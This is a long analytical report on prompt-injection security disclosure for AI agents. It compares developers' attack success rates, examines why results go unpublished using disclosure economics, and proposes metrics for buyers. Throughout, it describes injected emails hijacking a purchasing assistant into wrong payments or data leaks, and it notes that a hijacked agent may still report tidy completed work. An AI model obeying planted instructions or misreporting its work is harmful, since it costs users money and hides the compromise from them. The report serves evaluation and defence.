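| Score out of 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.910 on search and function calls | OpenAI | Higher | Number of attacks, attempts per attack, safeguards |
| Relative improvement | Claude Opus 5.5, similar to or better than Opus 5 | Anthropic | The gain is larger | Starting rate and size of the change |

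Only the two figures in the first row can be compared with each other, and even that comparison needs the caveat about safeguards. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 would give something like a failure rate, but it would still describe different attacks and an unknown number of attempts.

Readers can't convert a relative improvement into a rate unless the developer also publishes the starting rate. In July's browser test with extended thinking and no safeguards, the attack success rate was 88% lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. It fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, which was still about four times Sonnet 5's rate. The title of Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also describes a relative improvement, this time for Claude Haiku 5.5, but "much better" could mean a drop from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%.

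Relative claims can also miss a route of attack that the model has become worse at resisting. Opus 5.5 is better at resisting instructions in web pages and tools, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that it is worse when staff paste the text in themselves. In its July card, Anthropic defined prompt injection as malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Tests built on that definition would not include a supplier's email that an employee pastes into a purchasing assistant's chat window.

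### What happens when a benchmark wears out

Comparisons over time are no easier, because a benchmark stops being useful once models nearly always pass it. Anthropic used to report results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as in its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave that model's attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Some competing models reached 92%.

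By June 2026, Claude models had scored at or near the best possible score on ART for several releases. In that month's card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic replaced ART with the IPI benchmark, for the sensible reason that ART no longer distinguished one Claude model from the next or from other companies' models.

But the change means that older and newer results can't be compared directly. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 33.6% within ten attempts on ART, and Opus 5 had 3.6% within ten on the September version of IPI. These rates come from different attacks and scenarios, so they don't show how much of the ninefold drop is a real improvement. Anthropic also reported ART results for up to 100 attempts but reports IPI results for only up to 15, so the newer figures don't show what a very persistent attacker could achieve.

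OpenAI's connector test has also reached its maximum score. Scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5, so the test can't show improvement in later models. The search and function-calling test still separates models, and a buyer would learn more from it than from another perfect connector score.

When a test changes, developers can keep results somewhat comparable by running the old and new versions on the same models, as Anthropic did in September with Shade. Opus 5's rate was 2.68% on the old version and 90.93% on the new one, so readers can see that the increase came from a stronger attacker rather than weaker defences. If Anthropic had published only the new result beside July's 0.56%, the model would have seemed to become about 160 times easier to attack.

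In its August update, OpenAI instead gives a general warning against direct comparison with content-safety scores from earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns some earlier models for each new card, and those results are the safest basis for judging progress.

### Buying an agent built on someone else's model

The purchasing assistant's developer might build it on Opus 5 and send the manufacturer Anthropic's system card as evidence of security. The manufacturer could learn from the card that Opus 5 resists widely effective attacks better than most competing models. That helps in choosing between two otherwise similar assistants, but the card doesn't include any tests of the assistant itself.

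The lowest rates in the card may not apply to another company's assistant, which may lack the probes and auto mode that Anthropic describes as protections in its own products. The results without safeguards are a more cautious starting point, but they come from Anthropic's or Gray Swan's scaffolds and may not carry over to the other company's scaffold.

If the fallback sends the assistant's requests to an older model whenever a classifier intervenes, the buyer needs results for both models. The fallback would probably matter less for purchasing than for programming, because about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the IPI benchmark fell back, compared with fewer than 10% in tool use and computer use.

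The developer also adds parts that the model provider has never tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends testing connectors, retrieval systems, uploads and browsing tools as well as the underlying model. For the purchasing assistant, that means sending hostile emails to the real mailbox connection and counting how often the assistant prepares a wrong payment. TechRepublic also recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's permissions. The developer would have to write and test that check, so its failure rate can't appear in Anthropic's card.

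Results from smaller or enterprise developers could fill this gap but are hard to find. The 2025 AI Agent Index lists no agent-specific system card from any of these developers. Every rate in the cards discussed here is for a model from a company that trains its own models, and a buyer of a product like HubSpot Breeze has no comparable figure for the finished agent.

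## Why do developers leave security results out?

Developers rarely explain why they publish no security results, so most explanations are inferences from what they do publish. The best-documented explanation is that several companies often share control of an agent, and none of them can test all of it. This explanation is incomplete, because even companies that train their own models publish no system card for most of their agents. A simpler explanation, suggested by economic theory, is that developers lose little by leaving out security results if buyers don't treat the omission as a bad sign.

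### Divided control

Staufer and colleagues describe a chain of dependencies that runs from the model provider to the organisation using the agent. For the purchasing assistant, it has four steps:

1. The model provider trains the model, which largely determines how the assistant reacts to instructions planted in an email.
2. The developer writes the scaffold, including any filter on incoming email and any check on payments.
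3. Someone configures the assistant by choosing its tools and permissions and deciding which actions need a person's approval. This may be the developer or the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer deploys it, connecting its own mailbox and contracts and assigning staff to release payments.

The provider can't test a payment check that the developer hasn't written yet. The developer doesn't know which mailbox and contracts the manufacturer will connect. The manufacturer knows its own setup but can't inspect the model.

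Some companies control much more of this chain than others. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot controls the scaffold of Breeze, but OpenAI supplies the model and customers can design their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot may see only part of what its customers do with these agents. Every company in the Index has limited control over how its agent interacts with outside tools.

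Developers have a harder time giving a single test result when customers can configure the agent. Breeze agents need a person's approval by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act without approval. The second kind would be much easier to attack. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose between models from different providers, and 20 accept tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. A developer offering three models and two approval settings would have six versions to test before a customer connected any tools.

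The division of control is documented, but its effect on disclosure is an inference, and the Index also contains evidence against that inference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make ten of the 30 agents and train their own models, yet only four of those ten agents have their own system cards. A developer with less control could also test a typical configuration. For example, HubSpot could connect a Breeze agent to a test mailbox, leave approval on, and report how often planted emails changed what the agent did. The result wouldn't apply to every customer, but all of them could use it as a starting point.

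When control of an agent is divided among companies, this may have more effect on whether anyone tests it than on whether the developer publishes the results. If each company assumes that another has tested the agent, there may be no results to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that the value of developers' transparency is limited by the information they have.

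### Model cards and compliance certificates

A developer can point to the model provider's system card instead of testing its own agent. In the University of Cambridge press release, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" this way. The phrase implies a motive, but the evidence is a pattern of missing documents. Some developers may sincerely believe the card is enough, and they would have some reason to, since the choice of model made more difference than the choice of scaffold in the ClawSafety tests. But the scaffold also made a difference, and the model provider's card can't cover the scaffold a developer adds.

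Compliance certificates may fill the same role for enterprise products. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms define safety mainly as compliance and data security. Of the 30 agents, 25 have at least one documented compliance standard and 25 have no published internal safety results, so at least 20 have a documented standard but no published results. Builder platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce also offer optional protections but publish little about the built-in ones. This leaves customers responsible for choosing safeguards without measurements of how well they work.

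It is less clear that certificates replace security tests. If they did, developers without certificates would have more reason to publish test results. But Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with no documented compliance standard, has public information in only one of the eight safety fields. One company is weak evidence, but this case fits another explanation, that some developers publish little of anything and others publish whatever their customers already ask for.

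### No agreed metric, high costs and frequent releases

Developers have no standard security test for agents that they could run and report. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes evaluation as often fragmented across subfields, and Shahriar's team likewise found a variety of benchmarks in papers on threats. Each developer has to choose its own attacks and definition of success, and critics can object to either.

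Without a standard, developers that test more rigorously can also look worse. Claude Opus 5 looked far easier to hijack in coding once Anthropic reported results from a stronger automated attacker. A competitor that ran only the weaker test could publish a better result. Developers may reasonably worry that buyers will compare results without checking how rigorous each test was.

The lack of a standard for security results is well documented, but it doesn't prevent disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results in their own formats. Capability tests are imperfect too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates how much model companies disclose, calls evaluation leaderboards "often flawed". Companies still publish capability results because the results help sell products. Without a standard, a security result is less useful and riskier to publish, but a developer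 with a strong commercial reason would probably publish one.

Cost is another plausible reason, though the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic's coding test took 8,000 attempts for one surface and one group of settings. Someone also has to build the scenarios and check which attacks worked. Most of this work costs about the same however many customers an agent has, so it is a greater burden for small developers.

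Frequent releases add to the cost of testing because each new version can make the last result out of date. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT a month after the model's July system card. A small developer whose model provider updates this often might finish testing one version just as customers move to the next.

But a developer can start by running a fixed set of existing attacks, which takes much less work than hiring people to invent new ones. Cost therefore explains the lack of adaptive tests better than the lack of any results, and it is a poor explanation for why the largest companies report none.

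### The economics of voluntary disclosure

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what happens when sellers know more about a product's quality than buyers do. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Sellers value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only cars with a quality below 1 are for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to buyers, who won't pay 1. The same problem arises at every price, so no cars are sold even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

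Agents fit Akerlof's model when buyers can't judge their security. A developer that spends a year making its agent harder to hijack gets the same price as a competitor that didn't. Akerlof notes that in such markets the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, so the developer has less reason to do the work.

Akerlof's sellers can't prove that a car is good. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered sellers whose statements buyers can check. His example is a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can keep quiet about the number but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who says nothing gets the price of an empty box, so a seller with any apples earns more by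 stating the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

#### A worked example

Suppose ten developers each sell one agent, and the agents differ only in security. A fully informed buyer would value them at 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95. Each developer knows its own agent's value, wants the highest price, and can stay silent but can't lie. Buyers know the range of values, know that every developer has a result, and can check any result for free. If a developer says nothing, buyers pay the average value of all the agents whose developers stay silent.

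If no developer discloses, that average is 72.5. Developers with better agents can get more by disclosing. When they do, the average for the remaining agents falls, which gives more developers a reason to disclose. The table shows this process when disclosure is free and when it costs 12.

| Round | Price of silence, free disclosure | Agents newly disclosed | Price of silence, disclosure costs 12 | Agents newly disclosed |
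|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 72.5 | 85, 90, 95 |
| 2 | 60 | 65, 70 | 65 | 80 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | 62.5 | 75 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 55 | 60 | None |
| 5 | 50 | None | | |

When disclosure is free, every developer except the worst has a reason to disclose. The worst developer gets 50 whether or not it discloses, and buyers can infer its value from its silence.

When disclosure costs 12, it stops after the five best agents. The developer of the agent worth 70 would keep only 58 after that cost, but earns 60 by staying silent. The result depends slightly on what buyers expect. If they already expected that developer to disclose, it would earn only 57.5 by staying silent, so it would disclose, and six developers would disclose in total.

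The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia modelled the role of cost in 1983. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the result that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news has to be before a firm discloses it. In the example, the cost could include the test, the staff time to explain the results, and any business lost to customers who misread them.

Suppose disclosure still costs 12, but buyers aren't sceptical and keep paying 72.5 for any agent whose developer doesn't disclose its security results. Only the developers of the agents worth 85, 90 and 95 disclose. The developer of the agent worth 80 would keep 68 after disclosing, so it doesn't disclose and gets 72.5. The developer of the worst agent also gets 72.5, which is 22.5 more than the agent is worth.

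#### When buyers can't interpret silence

Buyers of AI agents usually don't know whether a developer has a result, and they can't find out from a "None found" in the Index. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that if product tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with bad results can stay silent and look like one whose tests were inconclusive.

The same thing happens in the worked example if each agent has an even chance of having been tested and buyers can't tell which ones have. Even when disclosure is free, buyers then value an agent with no disclosed result at about 68, because many such agents are merely untested. Developers therefore disclose results of 70 or more and withhold results of 65 or less.

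People may also be less sceptical than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news but withheld bad news, although the theory predicts they would disclose both. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld information. Senders' guesses about how receivers would react were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

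Companies buying agents may do better than people in a laboratory, because they can ask questions and hire specialists. But they may get little feedback, because an agent can still produce a tidy summary of completed work after a successful attack. A buyer may therefore never learn that its agent was less secure than it assumed.

#### When buyers can't check or understand a figure

The theory also assumes that buyers can check what a seller discloses. Buyers can easily count apples, but they would struggle to check an attack success rate without the attacks, the scenarios and access to the same version of the agent. If buyers can't check the results, a developer with a weak agent can publish impressive figures, and an honest result loses much of its value.

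Grossman notes that when quality is too hard to describe or verify, a seller can offer a warranty against something the buyer can observe, such as a car breaking down. Warranties work less well for agents because a buyer may not notice a hijacking, or may not be able to tell whether the model, the scaffold or the buyer's own configuration was at fault.

Even a truthful figure can mislead people who don't know how to read it. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) describes another experiment, in which senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complicated to make their reports. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found in *Spin Doctors* that senders also benefited from vague reports, which fooled the less sophisticated receivers. A claim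 that an agent is "more resistant" to prompt injection is vague in this sense, whatever the developer's reason for making it.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman also reports the most favourable facts when the buyer can take in only a few. A developer with results for five surfaces and room for one number in its sales material would have the same incentive to report the best result.

Better measurement could lead developers to disclose more security results. Richarson describes a later model by Verrecchia in which firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. By this reasoning, developers leave security results out partly because there is no agreed metric. Buyers have little reason to penalise a developer for withholding a number that would be hard to interpret.

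### Unfavourable comparisons and liability

Developers have a commercial reason not to publish a result that looks worse than a competitor's, and their disclosure record is consistent with that motive. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

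Companies also avoid giving up control over what others publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitments to share evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest at 77%, followed by OpenAI at 64%. Google DeepMind, which did not commit to publishing results, scored 43%. All 12 scored zero on allowing outside evaluators to report independently and without suppression. The scores cover general safety frameworks, so they are only indirect evidence about agent security. They also measure only written commitments, and a company may allow more in practice.

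*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let outside evaluators in if the findings stay private. This is also an inference about motives, but it is plausible because competitors can't use a private report in their sales presentations. The paper warns that announcing a review without its findings could create a false sense of security. The developer would then get some of the benefit of a good result, whatever the evaluators found.

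Liability could also discourage publication. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that reporting risks could make lawsuits from harmed customers more likely, but it doesn't quote a developer giving this reason. If the purchasing assistant's developer had published a 3% attack success rate, a manufacturer that lost money might argue that the developer knew its product was unsafe, though the developer could reply that it had warned the manufacturer.

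Keeping results private may offer only limited protection, because a court could order a company to hand over internal test records. Fear of liability might therefore discourage testing more than it discourages publication, since a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over.

Developers can leave out an agent's security results partly because no general law requires them to publish them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as rules on risk reporting, but these concern developers of the most advanced models. The lack of a legal requirement doesn't explain why a developer would choose to leave the results out.

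### Could publishing results help attackers?

Of the possible explanations, concern about helping attackers comes closest to being supported by a developer's own statement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index reports that Anthropic and Google justify withholding some information on security grounds. It doesn't report that either company gives this reason for withholding attack success rates, and Anthropic publishes many of them. The strength of the argument depends on what the developer would publish.

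Developers have a strong reason to withhold **working attacks**. An attacker could copy a published text that hijacks the purchasing assistant and send it to every company using the product. With ordinary software, publishing the details of a flaw usually becomes much safer once customers have installed a fix. But if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, an attack could remain useful for years in slightly altered forms. It could also work on other companies' products. Each attack in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against several models, so releasing them would put more than one developer's customers at risk. Developers could also train their models on the released attacks, and the benchmark would then no longer measure resistance to new ones.

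Developers have an equally good reason to leave the details of an **unpatched flaw** out of their published test results, but only until they fix it. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose sensitive data through a malicious email without the user clicking on anything. EchoLeak has been publicly reported and patched, so that reason no longer applies to it.

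Aggregate attack success rates are much safer to publish. An overall rate for Opus 5 doesn't reveal which attacks worked. It could still help an attacker choose a target, especially if the developer breaks it down by surface. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 was much easier to hijack in the browser than in coding, so an attacker who saw those rates would have reason to target the browser. But attackers can learn much the same thing by experimenting, and buyers need the breakdown to decide which surfaces to connect. A developer worried about one bad rate could add a safeguard, test again and publish both results.

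Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep secrets from competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but that they make independent study harder. The purchasing assistant's developer may not want competitors to copy its standing instructions or the design of its payment check. The developer could keep both private and still report the number of trials, what the attacker could do, and how many wrong payments the assistant prepared.

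The risk of helping attackers therefore justifies withholding attack texts indefinitely and details of unpatched flaws temporarily, but it gives developers little reason to withhold the overall attack success rate or the test conditions.

### Why research papers leave security out

Academic groups have different incentives from companies, and secrecy probably doesn't explain why most of them leave security results out. They released the code for nearly all the academic systems in the first AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues also recall that academic groups were especially likely to reply to enquiries for that edition. Groups this open would probably have published security results if they had them.

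One likely reason is that developers don't need security results to get a paper published. A paper introducing an agent usually has to show that the agent completes tasks better than earlier ones, so developers run capability benchmarks. A security test doesn't support that argument and could weaken it. Papers on attacks show the reverse pattern. Most of the threat papers that Shahriar's team reviewed report attack success, but far fewer also report how much legitimate work the agent still completed. In both cases, researchers seem to measure what supports their paper's main claim. This is an inference, because neither pattern shows what the researchers or their reviewers were thinking.

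Developers may also leave security results out because many research agents are prototypes with no real users. An agent that reads invented supplier emails on a laboratory computer can't lose anyone's money, and its creators may reasonably leave security for later. Most of the medical agents that Njei and colleagues reviewed were evaluated only in simulations or laboratories. That reason is weaker once a group releases its code, because a company can build a product on it without knowing that nobody tested its security.

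Journal and conference requirements may also play a part. If reviewers don't expect a security test, a group with a deadline and a limited computing budget has little reason to run one. This cause has the weakest evidence of the three. Checking it would mean comparing papers about similar agents at venues with different requirements to see whether venues that ask for security tests get them.

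## Which metrics would inform a buyer?

The manufacturer buying a purchasing assistant worries that an outsider might hijack it, and that the protections against hijacking might stop it from doing its job. A few metrics cover both risks, and a developer could calculate most of them from the logs of one well-designed test.

### Attack success rate by surface and by harm

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. A buyer needs a separate rate for each combination of surface and harm. For the purchasing assistant, that means one rate for planted emails that cause a wrong payment, one for planted emails that cause it to leak contract prices, and the same two rates for attachments.

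CAISI found an average attack success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could give them a foothold for a wider break-in. They succeeded much less often at stealing files in bulk, but CAISI concluded that a severe harm shouldn't be ignored because its success rate is low.

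CAISI has since built a private test, HijackEval, that pairs each of four attacker tasks with each of three entry points (email, calendar events and documents). In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination, then measured that attack on another set. None of those attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. A developer could build the same kind of grid for the purchasing assistant, using its own entry points and harms.

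The rate can change depending on what counts as a success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes a strict count, where the agent must complete the attacker's goal with all the right details, from a relaxed count that includes attempts with wrong or missing details. If the purchasing assistant prepares a payment to the attacker but gets the account number wrong, only the relaxed count includes it. The manufacturer should prefer the relaxed count, because the assistant still tried to pay the attacker and failed only by mistake.

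The other detail is what counts as an attempt. In one set of browser tests, Anthropic calculated the attack success rate using only the attacks each model encountered. Suppose a tester sends 100 planted emails, and the purchasing assistant opens 60 and obeys six. The rate is 10% of the emails it read, or 6% of the emails sent. The first rate measures how well the model resists the attacks it sees, while the second is closer to the attacker's chance of success.

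### Success within k attempts

Success within k attempts is the probability that at least one of k attempts works. It would inform a buyer because an attacker whose first email fails can send another.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

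1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results in Anthropic's July test appeared earlier, had a p of 3.1%. With 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

A gap of this size can arise when some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Imagine 100 scenarios. In 22 of them, 14% of attempts succeed, and in the other 78, none do. The average success rate for a single attempt is 3.1%. Within 15 attempts, an attacker has about a 90% chance of succeeding in each of the 22 weak scenarios, so the overall success rate is 19.7%. In general, if scenarios differ in vulnerability, applying the formula to their average rate gives too high a figure, because extra attempts are wasted on the strong scenarios, and many of those on the weak ones come after the attacker has already succeeded.

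Sol's two rates aren't enough to confirm this explanation, but Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 clearly shows the same pattern. The automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded, which is about 15 successes. If every scenario had been equally weak, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in around nine of them. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

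Attempts may also resemble one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large number of attacks from a red team (people or programs that attack a system to test it) may be one attack repeated many times. If the first version fails, near copies will probably fail too, so 15 similar attempts are a weaker test than 15 different ones.

The formula's error can grow as an attacker makes more attempts. From Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt attack success rate of 4.7% on the older ART benchmark, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but The Decoder reported 33.6% and 63%. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reported 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula predicts near certainty.

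These gaps are only partly reassuring. A manufacturer whose work resembles one of the 22 weak scenarios faces a 90% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, far higher than the measured 20% or the predicted 38%. Buyers also can't reliably calculate the single-attempt rate from the 15-attempt rate, because the measured 20% would imply a single-attempt rate of 1.5%, half the true one. They therefore need the measured success rates within k attempts, for several values of k, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

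The useful value of k depends on how much effort an attempt takes and how soon someone would notice. A stranger could email the purchasing assistant every working day for three weeks, making 15 attempts with almost no effort. "Attempt" needs a definition here too. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), each attempt is a separate run in which software first optimises an attack and then tries it, so 15 attempts are a much stronger attack than 15 ready-made emails.

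### Utility with and without attack

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, and one too incompetent to carry out the attacker's instructions can score nearly as well. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in only 4.24% of cases, but the model completed only 24.85% of users' tasks in the same test. Further training lowered the attack success rate to 0.91% and raised the task completion rate to 31.82%. An additional training step cut successful attacks to zero but lowered task completion by nearly four percentage points. A buyer who saw only the attack rates could not tell that the first change improved both measures while the second gave up some task completion for security.

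*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public test environment for agents, pairs the two by design. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools, invented data, a list of ordinary user tasks (97 across the four settings) and a list of attacker goals. Combining every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting produces 629 security cases. In one bank case, which is very nearly the purchasing assistant's situation, the user's task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

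After each run, ordinary code inspects the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts. It checks separately whether the user's task is complete and whether the attacker's goal is. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
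- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Under this definition, the purchasing assistant fails if it prepares every correct payment but also one to the attacker, because the extra payment is a side effect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* defines utility under attack more loosely, as whether the agent still fulfils the user's request, so the same run could pass. Developers should state which definition they use.

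In the 2024 results, which are now out of date, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weak ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, though often with stronger attacks than the original ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks automatically, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, among other models, on AgentDojo's tasks. With no defence, the standard attacks worked in fewer than 10% of cases. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The generated attacks got past the filter in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking. A buyer who saw only the 0.0% would not know that the agent fails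 almost half its ordinary tasks and can still be hijacked.

*AutoDojo* also suggests that attacks are more likely to succeed when employees phrase their requests loosely. In the banking tasks, with no defence, attacks on the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action most open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified everything. For example, "Deal with whatever the supplier is asking for" is more dangerous than "pay invoice 1043 to the account on file". A developer that tests only fully specified requests will publish a lower attack success rate than most offices would see.

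### Legitimate actions wrongly blocked

Utility falls for many reasons, including the agent's incompetence, so a buyer also needs to know how much of the loss the safeguards cause. The wrongful block rate is the share of the agent's attempted legitimate actions that safeguards stop. A developer can compute the same rate for incoming content.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters because nearly all of an agent's work is legitimate. If the manufacturer receives 2,000 supplier emails a week and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone in purchasing has to sort out 20 emails a week. Staff who get tired of this may switch the filter off. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, a detector that aborted the agent's run whenever it suspected an injection raised so many false alarms that it significantly reduced the agent's utility.

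Requests for clarification should be counted separately. In the AgentDojo tests in *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions had an attack success rate of zero, but according to the logs it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. *Render Before Reading* therefore used an instruction telling the model that it had enough information and should not ask for more, which made sense for isolating the defence. But many finance managers would welcome an assistant that asks before preparing an ambiguous payment, and would want to know how often it does so.

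### Unsafe action rate and policy adherence rate

An attack can miss its target and still do damage. For example, a planted email might tell the purchasing assistant to pay the attacker, and the assistant might instead send the attacker a contract with a question about the invoice. The attack success rate for payments would not include this leak. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach agents, proposes two measures that would include such cases.

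The unsafe action rate (UAR) is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks policy at least once:

UAR = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{violation(s)}, summed over every scenario s in the set S

The policy adherence rate (PAR) is the share of individual actions that comply with policy:

PAR = Σ 1{compliant(a)} / |A|, summed over every action a in the set A

Here, |S| is the number of scenarios, |A| is the number of actions, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

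UAR and PAR can give very different impressions of the same test. If the purchasing assistant goes through 1,000 hostile scenarios, takes ten actions in each, and makes one forbidden payment in each of 50 scenarios, its UAR is 5%. Its PAR is 99.5%, because 9,950 of its 10,000 actions were fine. Harmless steps, such as opening files, inflate PAR. Dehghantanha notes that PAR is roughly 1 − UAR only when each scenario is hostile and involves a single action. UAR is more useful to a buyer, while PAR mainly helps an engineer see how the violations are spread.

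UAR can also make an assistant look safer than it is, because Dehghantanha's set S includes both harmless and hostile scenarios. Adding 4,000 harmless scenarios with no violations to the test above would lower the rate from 5% to 1%, although the assistant would be just as easy to attack. The developer should report UAR separately for the two groups.

Both measures also depend on a written policy, and a lax policy gives a good score, so the manufacturer should ask to see the policy. For the purchasing assistant, the policy might forbid paying accounts that are not on file and emailing contract prices outside the firm. A developer whose policy covered only payments would record no violation if the assistant emailed those prices to an outsider.

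### Time to detect and stop a compromise

Dehghantanha defines time-to-contain as the time from the start of an incident to its containment, whether by an automatic cut-off or by a person. To measure it, Dehghantanha recommends running drills with safe, staged incidents and reporting the median and the slowest cases.

Qi and colleagues list a similar measure, alert-to-intervention latency, which starts later, at the alert. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads a planted email at 9:00 and begins following it. An alert sounds at 15:00, and someone disconnects the assistant at 15:10. The latency is ten minutes, which measures how well the staff respond, but the compromise gave the attacker six hours and ten minutes.

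Drills that nobody notices have no containment time, and a developer who leaves them out will report a shorter median time. Developers should therefore report the number of undetected drills alongside the median.

The manufacturer also has to compare how quickly it can contain the assistant with how quickly each harm happens. If someone in accounts releases the day's payments at 16:00, stopping the assistant at 15:10 saves the money, but it can't recall contract prices that the assistant emailed at 9:01. For leaks, quick detection mainly limits how much more goes out, so preventing the first email matters more.

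### The damage that permissions allow

None of the rates so far measure how much damage a single successful attack could do. The manufacturer can calculate an upper limit from the assistant's permissions, without running any attacks, by following David C's advice to assume that the attacker directly controls every tool. If the purchasing assistant can prepare 50 payments a day of up to €20,000 each, it could submit at most €1 million a day to the accounts department. If it can read every contract and send email to any address, it could leak every contract.

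An expected loss would be more informative than a ceiling, but it requires knowing how often attackers will try, and nobody knows that for a new product. Dehghantanha proposes an expected-cost measure called cost-exploit susceptibility. It takes a given attacker's behaviour and averages the total cost of the agent's actions over a fixed period:

CES = E[c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_T)]

Here c(a_t) is the price of the action at step t, and E is the average over many possible runs. The price covers computing, storage, data transfer and calls to paid services. The measure therefore suits attacks that increase these costs. A developer would have to add stolen money and leaked data to the measure for it to describe the purchasing assistant's main risks.

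Another of Dehghantanha's measures, privilege-escalation distance, is the smallest number of steps between untrusted content and a powerful action. If a supplier's email goes to the model and the model can call the payment tool, the distance is two steps, and a required approval before payment makes it three. The measure is easy to calculate and useful for spotting a missing barrier. But it can't replace a test, because a careful approval and one given without checking each count as one step.

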